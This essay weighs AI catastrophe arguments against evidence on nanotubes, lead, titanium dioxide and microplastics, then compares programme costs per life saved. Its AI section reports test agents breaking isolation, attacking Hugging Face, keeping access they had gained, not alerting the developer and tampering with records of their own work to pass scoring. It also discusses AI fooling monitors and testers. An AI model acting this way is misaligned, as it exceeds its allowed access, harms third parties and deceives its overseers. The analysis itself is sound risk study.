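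The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year. METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

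METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, roughly the result of adding 80 per cent of METR's extra 0.9 to the original pace. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent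 chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Only three months earlier, the same group had been much less sure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an easier milestone, AI that could replace a company's human programmers. Their middle estimates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and one of them gave a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. Even in their fastest model, the chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7 by November had been less than 4 per cent. They were right to revise a forecast that had missed so badly, but the size of the miss is also a reason not to trust the new one too much.

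None of this refutes Thorstad's claim that self-improvement wouldn't keep accelerating for long enough, because both cases in the simple model look like a single jump in speed at the start. But the forecast for 2027 doesn't need an explosion. Lifland and colleagues get roughly the same date by assuming that progress continues at its recent pace. Thorstad's argument applies more strongly to what happens afterwards.

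Carlsmith's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion either. He put little emphasis on rapid self-improvement, and his six premises could all come true over several decades. Disproving the explosion would therefore break El Louadi's chain, which includes it, but would not refute Carlsmith's argument. It would make his later premises less likely, because slower progress gives people more time to notice and fix problems.

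### Whether capable AI would have dangerous goals

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that "goal-directed" covers much weaker behaviour than consistently steering the world towards some outcome, which is what people who expect AI to seek power usually imagine. For example, a program can book a holiday, and revise the plan when a flight is full, without pursuing any goal after the customer logs off.

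Businesses have good reason to want AI that gets things done, but this only requires the weaker kind of goal-directed AI. They may even prefer it, since an assistant that follows familiar procedures is easier to trust than one that pursues a result by any means available. Some theorists reply that an agent with inconsistent goals wastes effort, so a capable one will tend to make its goals consistent. Grace answers that this doesn't establish how strong the tendency is, or what goals an inconsistent system would end up with. She concludes that the pressure towards goal-directed AI may be real but too weak to produce the dangerous kind.

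Carlsmith avoided assuming that AI would maximise anything. His argument only requires powerful agents that pursue objectives by planning and have some understanding of how power is useful. Grace's objection therefore barely weakens the premise about incentives. It is stronger against the next two premises, since an AI whose objectives end with the task has less reason to pretend to be aligned for months, or to keep power it has gained.

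Some evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass anyway.

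The agents' behaviour was more goal-directed than the holiday program's. They kept going for days, divided up the work, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also sought access to computers unrelated to their assignment, because that access looked useful. Carlsmith predicted this pattern, in which a system seeks some kind of power as a means to another goal.

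But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and METR found no sign that most of them had a larger one. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended. The agents on the message board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The case weakens Grace's objection as it applies to goals that last a few days, but not to goals that last years.

### Whether developers can make powerful agents safe

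According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking a real company was outside their task. Most carried on, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI. One agent refused to delete or reboot anything at Hugging Face because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access gained in the attack.

Carlsmith considered a similar case. He suggested that developers might train away the worst kinds of power-seeking, such as directly harming people, but leave a system that still sought power in other ways. If so, it is not enough for an AI to know the rules, or to obey only those that seem most serious.

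The incident also bears on whether developers would notice a problem in time. He gave the alignment premise only 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before a system was widely used. Pretending to be aligned seemed to him a fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have a reason for. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Tests are less informative when the AI being tested alters the evidence.

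The agents were not very good at it, though, and investigators found out. The agents knew that someone was testing them, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got their answers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition for the catastrophe, meaning that some AI systems must know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in real use.

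Developers now monitor what agents do as well as testing them beforehand. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Such monitoring provides some protection, and Carlsmith counted it among the things that could keep an imperfect system safe. But we can't infer from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

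The alignment premise is about relative difficulty, so a single failure doesn't establish it. OpenAI might easily prevent the next incident by removing impossible tasks from its tests and isolating agents properly. The harder problem is whether methods that work on today's models will work on models that understand those methods better than their developers do. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as calling the question of whether alignment is solvable when AI fully develops its own successors "something we are least certain about". Rare faults might pass from one generation of models to the next and become more common and less well understood.

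Lifland and colleagues go further and say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. This is the judgement of people who study the subject closely, and no one can measure whether it is right until such a system exists.

### From an accident to the loss of control

The threshold in the fourth premise is a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage. It was the sort of early warning Carlsmith hoped for, and he gave the premise a probability of 65 per cent, rather than a higher one, partly because he expected people to see several such warnings and respond.

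The attack therefore affects this premise in two ways. Some AI agents have now broken into systems they were told nothing about, so it is more likely that others will. The attack also gives companies and governments a reason to act while the damage is small. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was pessimistic about the second effect. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. If later systems are better at hiding what they do, a lack of further incidents would be hard to interpret.

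Even a trillion-dollar disaster would leave humanity in charge. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, but the country kept control of its future. Carlsmith thought there was a 60 per cent chance that misaligned AI would do no worse than costly damage, because people would recall products, pass laws and reach international agreements. People have held back from technologies before, using less nuclear power because of accidents and avoiding human cloning mainly because of ethical concerns.

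Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control either. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so cleverer machines would control ours. Carlsmith accepts the comparison only in part, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace adds that large companies already pursue goals with abilities no single person has, yet they have not taken over the world. Carlsmith answers that companies are made of people, who limit what the companies can do and mostly share human values, and that an AI system would have neither restraint.

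The main reason for worry is that misaligned AI would act against efforts to contain it, whereas asbestos can kill but does not resist removal. In the catastrophe that Carlsmith describes, the AI might earn money, hire or deceive people, copy itself, or behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Companies that took expensive precautions might also fall behind those that didn't. All these problems become worse if AI improves quickly, so METR's finding about acceleration should raise the probability of this premise, though nobody can say by how much.

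No current experiment can settle whether AI could disempower humanity. Researchers can measure related abilities, such as how persuasive a model is or how well it hides from a monitor. But testing a system too weak to take over cannot show what a stronger one would do, and letting a strong enough system try would cause the disaster. Experiments also cannot settle the part of the alignment premise about AI that outwits its testers, since such a system might behave well only because it recognised the test.

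The last premise is that a future in which AI had taken power from humanity would be bad, which experiments can't settle. Some people are hopeful about such a future because they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this because making a program built to lose at chess more intelligent only makes it better at losing. He adds that some AI systems may deserve moral concern and that people might one day rightly choose to share power with them, but he considers it a catastrophe for people to lose that choice.

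### The opposite chain

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs a long list of conditions. He gives a probability of more than 90 per cent to AI ruining humanity's future within our lifetimes. To avoid this, someone needs a workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent others from destroying the world with it. Researchers need to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that have the technology need to be run well enough to use the solution. In his view, failure to meet any one of these conditions is enough to cause ruin.

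On this view, someone can be very pessimistic without thinking any single task hopeless. If three conditions each had a 46 per cent chance of being met and were independent, all three would be met about one time in ten. But they are not independent, since a world competent enough to solve alignment is more likely to have well-run laboratories. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, or incompetent, with a 12 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 46 per cent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three rises to about 26 per cent.

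Soares and Carlsmith disagree about what happens if nobody does anything remarkable, so better arithmetic alone would not resolve their dispute. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel much less worried if he learned that even one of his premises was false. For example, if aligned systems turn out to be fairly easy to build, the main route to catastrophe that he describes is closed, though others may remain. Soares thinks that careless companies and hostile governments could still ignore an easy solution.

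The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for each of their positions. OpenAI's safeguards failed in several ways at once, as Soares would expect of organisations that have to get everything right. But the failure was survivable, and outside investigators published an account of it the following month. Soares's argument assumes a point after which such mistakes are no longer survivable. That point may well exist, but nobody can test this assumption, or the disempowerment premise, in advance.

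### Updating the figures

A rough calculation shows how much the recent evidence on capability changes. If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their 2021 values, the total is:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9 per cent

Treating the first two premises as certain, and changing nothing else, raises the risk from about 5 to about 10 per cent. This is an illustration, not a new estimate, and it isn't Carlsmith's reason for raising his own figure in 2022. The first two premises are not quite certain, and the assumption that nothing else changes is almost certainly wrong.

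The probability of the alignment premise should change. When Carlsmith gave it 40 per cent, he noted that researchers had about fifty years to make progress. If powerful agents arrive in the late 2020s, researchers will have had less than ten. Raising that premise to 60 per cent and leaving the rest of the illustration unchanged gives a total of 15 per cent. A critic might accept that change and still think that governments would stop misaligned AI long before it could disempower everyone. Lowering the disempowerment premise from 40 to 10 per cent would then reduce the total to about 4 per cent.

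Before 2021 a critic could reasonably say that an AI catastrophe required a technology nobody knew how to build. That objection gave Kelly's and Ceglowski's lists some of their force, and it is still the strongest one against grey goo. For AI, the two premises about whether powerful agents will exist never did more than halve the total, and they now reduce it very little. To reach a figure far below 1 per cent, a critic has to assign low probabilities to the remaining premises, where the evidence is thinnest. Putting both the alignment and disempowerment premises at 10 per cent, for instance, would give about 0.6 per cent. That is a possible view, but it requires confidence that alignment will probably be manageable and that people will probably recover if it isn't, and a lack of evidence about those premises does not justify that confidence.

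## The evidence on harm from nanomaterials and other materials

Critics who rank superintelligence and grey goo below toxic materials need strong evidence that the materials do harm. That evidence exists for asbestos and lead but is much weaker for engineered nanomaterials, even though the Royal Society and Nordmann wanted people to study these instead of remote possibilities.

Anthony Seaton, a professor of medicine, belonged to the working group behind the 2004 report. In Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), a collection of comments on the report, he recalled that members "had to rack our brains" to think of possible hazards. The physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles, but nobody understood how small particles affect living cells well enough to do the same for health. The group therefore reasoned by analogy, comparing roughly round nanoparticles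 with the particles in polluted air, and carbon nanotubes with asbestos.

### Five links from a particle to a disease

A nanomaterial makes someone ill only if five things happen:

1. **Release.** Particles come loose from a powder, a product or a manufacturing process.
2. **Exposure.** Someone breathes them in, swallows them or gets them on the skin.
3. **Uptake.** The particles get past the body's defences and reach vulnerable tissue.
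4. **Persistence.** They stay there, because they do not dissolve and the body cannot clear them.
5. **Disease.** The tissue's reaction eventually causes an illness.

This is a chain of assumptions too, but people already handle the materials, so researchers can test each link.

Nanomaterials certainly do get released. Nanotubes escape mainly while workers are making them, handling them or cleaning the reactor, usually as tangled clumps that can be small enough to inhale. In his foreword to the 2009 collection, Maynard mentioned 45 sites where people had put loose nanoparticles into soil or groundwater to clean up pollution. The 2004 report had recommended a ban on this until more was known.

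There is also some evidence that nanoparticles enter workers' bodies. Bocca, Battistini and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Metal Engineered Nanoparticles*, tested workers at two Italian companies. The blood of exposed workers contained about 10,000 indium oxide particles per millilitre, averaging 38 nanometres across, while the comparison group's blood contained none. This was a pilot study to develop a way of measuring exposure, and finding particles in the blood does not show that they cause disease.

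Evidence on the last link comes mostly from particles produced unintentionally. *Club Cells*, a review of occupational lung hazards, reports that studies of human populations have linked ultrafine particles to lung inflammation, asthma and heart disease, but that these particles came mainly from traffic, diesel exhaust and welding. Such particles carry a mixture of metals and combustion products, so a clean engineered particle of the same size may be less harmful.

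The review also describes a study of 14 factories in Taiwan, which followed 124 people who handled nanomaterials and 77 who did not. After six months, handling nanomaterials was associated with changes in markers of lung damage. *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials* (2024) reports a link between cumulative exposure and worse lung function, with tentative evidence that inflammation is part of the reason. Both findings are worrying, but the Taiwanese workers handled many materials, from nanotubes to nanosilver, so their results cannot show which material might be responsible.

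### Long carbon nanotubes

The comparison with asbestos rests on the theory that long, durable fibres are dangerous because the lungs cannot clear them. Cells called macrophages normally swallow particles that reach the deep lung and carry them away. A macrophage cannot enclose a fibre much longer than itself, so the fibre stays in the lung and the tissue around it becomes inflamed. Safety specialists therefore count fibres that are more than 5 micrometres long, less than 3 micrometres thick and more than three times as long as they are thick. Some nanotubes are long and straight enough to meet these criteria, while others curl into tangles that behave like ordinary particles.

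Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues tested the theory in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (2008). They injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long asbestos fibres, or short asbestos fibres. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. They looked for early damage over the following week.

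*Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a later review by members of the team, reports that long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos, whereas short asbestos and short, tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. Both the harmful and the harmless nanotubes were made of carbon, so the difference is good evidence that shape matters. But the pilot study was too short to detect cancer, and it skipped the first three links by injecting the fibres.

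Later experiments did find cancer. *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (2014) reports that between 40 and 100 per cent of the rats in each group developed tumours after being injected with one billion or five billion nanotubes each. The researchers called this proof that these nanotubes can cause mesothelioma in rats, but warned against using the figures to assess risk, because they did not know how much a rat would have to inhale for enough nanotubes to reach the lung lining. The experiment measured the chance of disease after a large injected dose, but not the chance of receiving such a dose by inhalation.

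*Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* (2016) reports an experiment in which rats breathed air containing 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams of nanotubes per cubic metre, six hours a day and five days a week, for two years. Lung cancer became more common in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. None of the rats developed mesothelioma. Even 0.2 milligrams is 200 times the workplace limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre recommended by NIOSH, the US occupational-safety institute. The experiment is strong evidence that one type of nanotube can cause lung cancer when inhaled, but the evidence linking nanotubes to mesothelioma still comes from experiments that injected them.

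Some nanotubes may also not persist in the lungs. In *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres*, researchers soaked nanotubes in imitation lung fluid for ten weeks. One long variety broke into shorter pieces, which then caused very little inflammation when injected into mice. Manufacturers might therefore be able to choose safer nanotubes, an option they don't have with asbestos.

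The history of asbestos shows why a lack of human cases is limited reassurance about carbon nanotubes. According to *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System*, doctors described lung damage in asbestos workers in 1898, but nobody reported a link with lung cancer until 1935 or with mesothelioma, a tumour of the lung lining, until 1943. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. If someone who began working with nanotubes in 2006 developed it, they would probably fall ill between 2036 and 2046. The absence of cases today is reassuring about diseases that develop quickly, but it is almost no evidence about mesothelioma.

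### The seven workers

In July 2009 Maynard wrote that, as far as he and his colleagues knew, new engineered nanomaterials had not harmed anyone. A few weeks later, *Exposure to nanoparticles is related to pleural effusion, pulmonary fibrosis and granuloma* (Song, Li and Du, 2009) seemed to contradict him. It described seven Chinese women, aged 18 to 47, who had become seriously ill after 5 to 13 months at a print plant. Two of them died.

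The women sprayed a plastic paste onto polystyrene boards, which a machine then heated to 100 °C. Their small workroom had little natural ventilation, the extractor had broken down five months before anyone identified the disease, and the women wore cotton gauze masks only occasionally. All seven had fluid around their lungs, and tissue samples showed scarring. Investigators found particles about 30 nanometres across in the paste, in the extractor and inside the women's lung cells, and concluded that the particles had probably caused the disease.

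In *Occupational Disease and Nanoparticles*, NIOSH specialists Howard, Geraci and Schulte replied that the evidence could not settle the question. Nobody had measured how many particles the women inhaled, established what the particles were made of, or shown that those in the lungs matched those in the paste. The paste also contained toluene and other chemicals, and hot plastic gives off fumes that can injure the lungs. Workers had become ill from spraying paint long before nanotechnology existed.

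Maynard raised similar objections in *New study seeks to link seven cases of occupational lung disease* (2020 Science, 2009). He also criticised Song and colleagues for citing animal experiments on carbon nanotubes, which the particles did not resemble. Yet he considered their paper a strong clinical study that could help prevent similar incidents. He thought the women would most likely have stayed well if their employer had followed long-accepted safety practices, whatever made them ill. A funder can draw the same lesson, since repairing an extractor protects workers from both fumes and nanoparticles.

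Song's team later gathered more information and identified silica nanoparticles and nanosilicates as likely causes. Other investigators then studied patients with unexplained fluid around the lungs. They detected silica in the fluid of four of eight patients who had been exposed to it at work, and in none of 16 people in a comparison group. These results make the original explanation more plausible than it was in 2009, but the numbers are small, and much larger silica particles can also damage the lungs.

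In 2014 Journeay and Goldman described a clearer but milder case from the United States. A 26-year-old chemist who weighed out nickel nanoparticles on an open bench developed a blocked nose and a flushed face, and her skin began to react to her earrings and belt buckle. Maynard's statement is therefore no longer true of every engineered nanomaterial. But there is still no known epidemic of nanomaterial disease, and the best-known deaths remain disputed.

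In 2009, Seaton imagined a medical research funder comparing the theoretical risk from nanoparticles with pandemics, an ageing population, alcohol and air pollution, and thought it obvious that "in terms of public health the issue was small". He did not expect this to remain true for ever, and he suggested that factories using nanotubes might need a sign warning of "asbestos-like materials". He was also wary of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Later evidence is reassuring, at least for titanium dioxide, which does not pass through intact skin according to BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide’s classification* (2025).

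### What the official classifications mean

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 substances definitely can, Group 2A probably can, and Group 2B possibly can. The evidence does not allow a classification for Group 3 substances, so they are not necessarily safe. The groups do not indicate how many people a substance is likely to harm, which also depends on how much of it they encounter.

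IARC's experts considered carbon nanotubes in 2014 and had no human cancer data. They put MWCNT-7, a long, rigid type, in Group 2B because it had caused tumours in rats and mice. They put all other carbon nanotubes in Group 3 because findings about one type did not reliably apply to the others.

The experts at the same meeting also classified two other fibres. They put fluoro-edenite, a volcanic mineral, in Group 1 because people in a Sicilian town built partly with it had high rates of mesothelioma. They put silicon carbide whiskers, an industrial substitute for asbestos, in Group 2A without any human data, because a majority thought the whiskers resembled asbestos closely enough to justify the higher group. Specialists can therefore accept the argument from shape, but in 2014 they did not accept it for nanotubes.

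Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues (2024), in *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*, gave multi-walled nanotubes high priority for a new review because of new evidence from animals and on how the fibres might cause cancer. That review has no date yet; the schedule IARC (2026) published in July lists cannabis smoking for November 2026 and lead and cadmium for October 2027. IARC notes that, for most of the 24 agents it has added to Group 1 since 2008–2009, key evidence came from studies of exposed people. Nanotubes could move to a higher group without such studies, as the whiskers show, but they are unlikely to join asbestos in Group 1 until those studies exist.

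The European Union has gone further than IARC. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024), which has applied since 1 May 2026, classifies multi-walled carbon tubes at least 5 micrometres long and at least 30 nanometres thick as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. The Commission found that objectors' evidence did not cast doubt on the science. The length requirement follows the theory that Poland and colleagues tested.

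### The dispute over titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint and toothpaste. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B) because rats that inhaled large amounts of it developed lung cancer. France's health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed in 2016 that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The EU's expert committee recommended the weaker label "suspected", and in 2019 the Commission adopted that label for powders containing at least 1 per cent of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

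Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. France and the Commission appealed and lost. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the expert committee had not considered every relevant factor when it assessed a key study. *Confirmation of the annulment of the classification of TiO2 as CMR 2* (CosmeticOBS, 2025) reported that the Commission published a notice in December 2025 confirming that the classification no longer applied.

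The scientific disagreement was partly about how full of particles the rats' lungs were. A lung that receives too much dust of almost any kind can no longer clear itself, and the resulting inflammation can lead to tumours. The committee had to judge whether the rats had passed that point, which depends on the volume of the particles as well as their weight. Nanoparticles form clumps with gaps inside, and if half of each clump is empty space, a given weight takes up twice as much room as it would without gaps. The rats' lungs might then have been more overloaded than the committee supposed, and their tumours less relevant to a worker who inhales far less.

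The judgment did not find titanium dioxide safe. The Court of Justice held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which particle density was appropriate. foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the outcome contradictory and warns that it could encourage industry to challenge other classifications. Better evidence may arrive soon, because ANSES expects manufacturers to deliver studies by the end of 2026 on how 13 forms of titanium dioxide affect the lungs. The agency recommends limiting workers' exposure to the nanoparticles to 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. The EU has banned the pigment from food since 2022 because its food-safety authority could not rule out damage to DNA.

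The safety of a widely used material can thus remain in dispute for ten years, despite decades of animal research. People who contrast "speculative" AI risk with "established" nanomaterial risk overlook how disputed nanomaterial risk still is.

### Hazards with a death toll

For some other materials, nobody seriously doubts that large numbers of people die. The World Health Organization gives these estimates of annual deaths worldwide:

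| Hazard | Deaths | Year | Main causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos at work | More than 200,000 | 2019 | Lung cancer, mesothelioma |
| Lead | More than 1.5 million | 2021 | Heart disease, stroke |
| Outdoor air pollution, mainly fine particles | 4.2 million | 2019 | Heart disease, stroke, lung disease |

Most of these deaths are calculated rather than counted one by one. A doctor can usually attribute a mesothelioma to asbestos, because the disease has few other causes, but cannot tell which heart attacks were due to lead. Researchers therefore combine the number of people exposed with the extra risk found in studies of exposed people. Suppose 20 per cent of a population is exposed to something that raises the risk of a fatal heart attack by half. The share of fatal heart attacks due to the exposure is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If 100,000 people die of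 heart attacks, about 9,000 would not have died then without the exposure.

Estimates of deaths from lead depend heavily on how much extra risk researchers assume exposure causes. Two World Bank economists, Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, estimated in 2023 that lead had caused about 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019, several times the figure in the table. The size of even a proven harm can therefore be very uncertain. Still, every serious estimate for lead is very large, while a credible range for deaths from engineered nanomaterials would start at zero.

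Lead also shows that cancer classifications are a poor guide to overall harm. IARC rates inorganic lead compounds only as probable carcinogens, yet lead kills far more people than asbestos does, mainly by damaging the heart and blood vessels.

Doctors have identified individual people harmed by silica dust from engineered stone, an artificial material used for kitchen worktops. The stone can be more than 90 per cent silica, and cutting it dry fills the air with fine dust that scars the lungs. In 2023 Fazio and colleagues described 52 Californian stone workers with the resulting disease, silicosis. Half were 45 or younger at diagnosis, and ten had died. Australia banned engineered stone from July 2024. Berrington de González and colleagues did not recommend that IARC classify engineered stone work separately, but silica dust has long been in Group 1.

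Governments are still tightening the rules on other known hazards. In October 2026 the European Parliament approved new workplace limits for cobalt and several other substances, according to The Brussels Times' *Dangerous chemicals face stricter limits in EU workplace safety overhaul* (2026), which links workplace carcinogens to 120,000 cancer cases a year. Countries can prevent many of these with existing methods. Employers know how to use water when cutting stone, and manufacturers know how to make paint without lead.

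### Microplastics

Microplastics, pieces of plastic less than 5 millimetres across, fall between the hazards known to kill people and those only suspected of causing harm. Far more people are exposed to them than to carbon nanotubes, since almost everyone eats, drinks and breathes in some plastic. It is uncertain how much of it stays in the body and whether it causes disease.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Nihart and colleagues measured plastic in the brains of people who had died in New Mexico. Typical samples from 2024 contained nearly 5 milligrams per gram of tissue, about 50 per cent more than samples from 2016. A small group of people with dementia had even higher levels. This difference does not show that plastic causes dementia, because the disease can weaken the barrier that keeps particles out of the brain.

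Other scientists doubt the measurements. The researchers heated their samples and identified plastics by the fragments released. The brain is rich in fat, which releases some of the same fragments as polyethylene, the most common plastic. Unless the laboratory removes all the fat first, the method may count fat as plastic. Plastic from laboratory equipment can also contaminate a sample. Critics think the true amounts could be much lower. A similar error in both years would not by itself explain the increase, but differences in how laboratories stored or prepared the samples might.

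The best evidence on disease is a 2024 study of Italian patients by Marfella and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Surgeons had removed fatty deposits from the patients' neck arteries, and the researchers tested the deposits for plastic. Over nearly three years, 30 of the 150 patients with detectable plastic had a heart attack or stroke or died, compared with 8 of the 107 without it. The difference is large, but people who take in more plastic may also differ in diet, work or income, and the study could not rule out contamination of the samples.

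Berrington de González and colleagues listed microplastics among the agents that IARC should not evaluate before 2030, because the existing evidence did not appear to support a classification. Their judgement covered only cancer and came before the brain study, but it is still a reason to doubt headlines that treat the harm as settled. Better laboratory methods and larger studies can at least answer the open questions within a few years.

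### Proven and suspected harms

"Near-term material harms" therefore covers two groups of materials. Lead, asbestos, silica dust and fine-particle pollution kill people now, as studies of people have shown. Long carbon nanotubes, titanium dioxide powder and microplastics might cause serious disease, but for each of them the evidence for at least one step between exposure and disease is missing or disputed.

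The argument for putting near-term harms first is strongest for materials already proven harmful, such as lead, which kills more than a million people a year. The danger from nanotubes is uncertain, as is the danger from superintelligence, so a critic needs some other reason to put nanotubes first. One reasonable candidate is that toxicologists can test nanotubes in animals without endangering anyone else. Another is that safety equipment that keeps out nanotubes also keeps out other dust. Waiting for proof would also repeat the mistake people made with asbestos.

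But that last reason is hard to apply only to nanotubes. Anyone who thinks society should act on animal experiments and an analogy, decades before the first confirmed cancer, accepts that a danger can deserve money before it has any victims. If funding required victims first, it would go to work on lead and clean air, and nanotubes would rank low along with superintelligence and grey goo.

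## How expected value changes the comparison

Defenders of speculative ethics hold that a severe outcome can deserve preparation even when it is unlikely. Whether it does depends on how far spending would lower its probability, how many people it would kill and how much the spending costs:

expected deaths prevented per dollar = (fall in probability × deaths if the catastrophe happens) ÷ cost

The fall in probability is the marginal risk reduction, which can be small even when the risk is large. Costs and benefits must cover the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) supposed that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. That is enough to justify warning sirens and teaching people to recognise the signs. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but Posner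 thought that in most places its annual cost would exceed the expected annual losses.

### Two programmes at the same price

Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million. Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths, perhaps by removing a toxic material from homes. Programme B slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The two prevent the same expected number of deaths if B lowers that chance by 1,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in eight million.

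| Total risk of the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Share of the risk B must remove to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 0.00125% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | More than all of it |

If the total risk is 1 per cent, B could fail almost completely and still match A. If it is one in a billion, even a perfect version of B would prevent only 8 expected deaths. People might call both risks "low", but the first is ten million times the second, so saying only that a catastrophe is improbable does not give a reason to prefer A.

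### What it costs to save a life

Programme A is an easy rival to beat, because it spends $100,000 for each death it prevents. Some health programmes cost far less. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a list that the charity evaluator last updated in September 2025, gives these average costs per life saved for money it directed in 2022–2024:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria
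- $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children
- $5,500 for mosquito nets

These figures are estimates too. In an older example from Guinea, GiveWell estimated that $4,500 would buy 1,001 nets, of which people would use 795, protecting 1,431 people. About 12 of these people would otherwise die each year, and trials suggest that nets prevent about 0.6 of those deaths a year. Nets last 2.1 years, so they would save 1.3 lives. GiveWell then reduced the figure to one life, because other funders would move some of their own money elsewhere in response to the donation. Researchers can check most of these steps because they have counted nets, the people who sleep under them, and deaths.

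At $4,000 a life, $100 million of malaria medicine saves 25,000 people. To match that, B would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 320,000, which is 25 times the reduction it needed to match A. If the total risk is 1 per cent, B must remove about 0.03 per cent of it, but if the total risk is one in a million, B cannot match the medicine even by eliminating the risk entirely.

Counting years of life makes B's task even harder. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years than the average victim of a worldwide catastrophe would. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the average loss at 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years, B has to achieve nearly twice as much as it would if we counted lives.

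These prices are for malaria and vitamin A programmes. Nobody can calculate a cost per life saved for a programme on carbon nanotubes, another near-term harm, because the number of deaths it would prevent is unknown.

### Where superintelligence and grey goo separate

A sceptic who gives low probabilities to Carlsmith's premises about alignment and disempowerment might put the risk from superintelligence at about 0.6 per cent. A $100 million programme would then match malaria medicine if it removed about one part in 1,900 of that risk. The sceptic may doubt that $100 million of research would achieve even this, but the number of assumptions in the scenario does not support that doubt.

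The catastrophe might also kill fewer than 8 billion people, since people could lose control of their future and still survive. If 2 billion died, the programme would have to remove about 0.2 per cent of the risk, four times as much as before.

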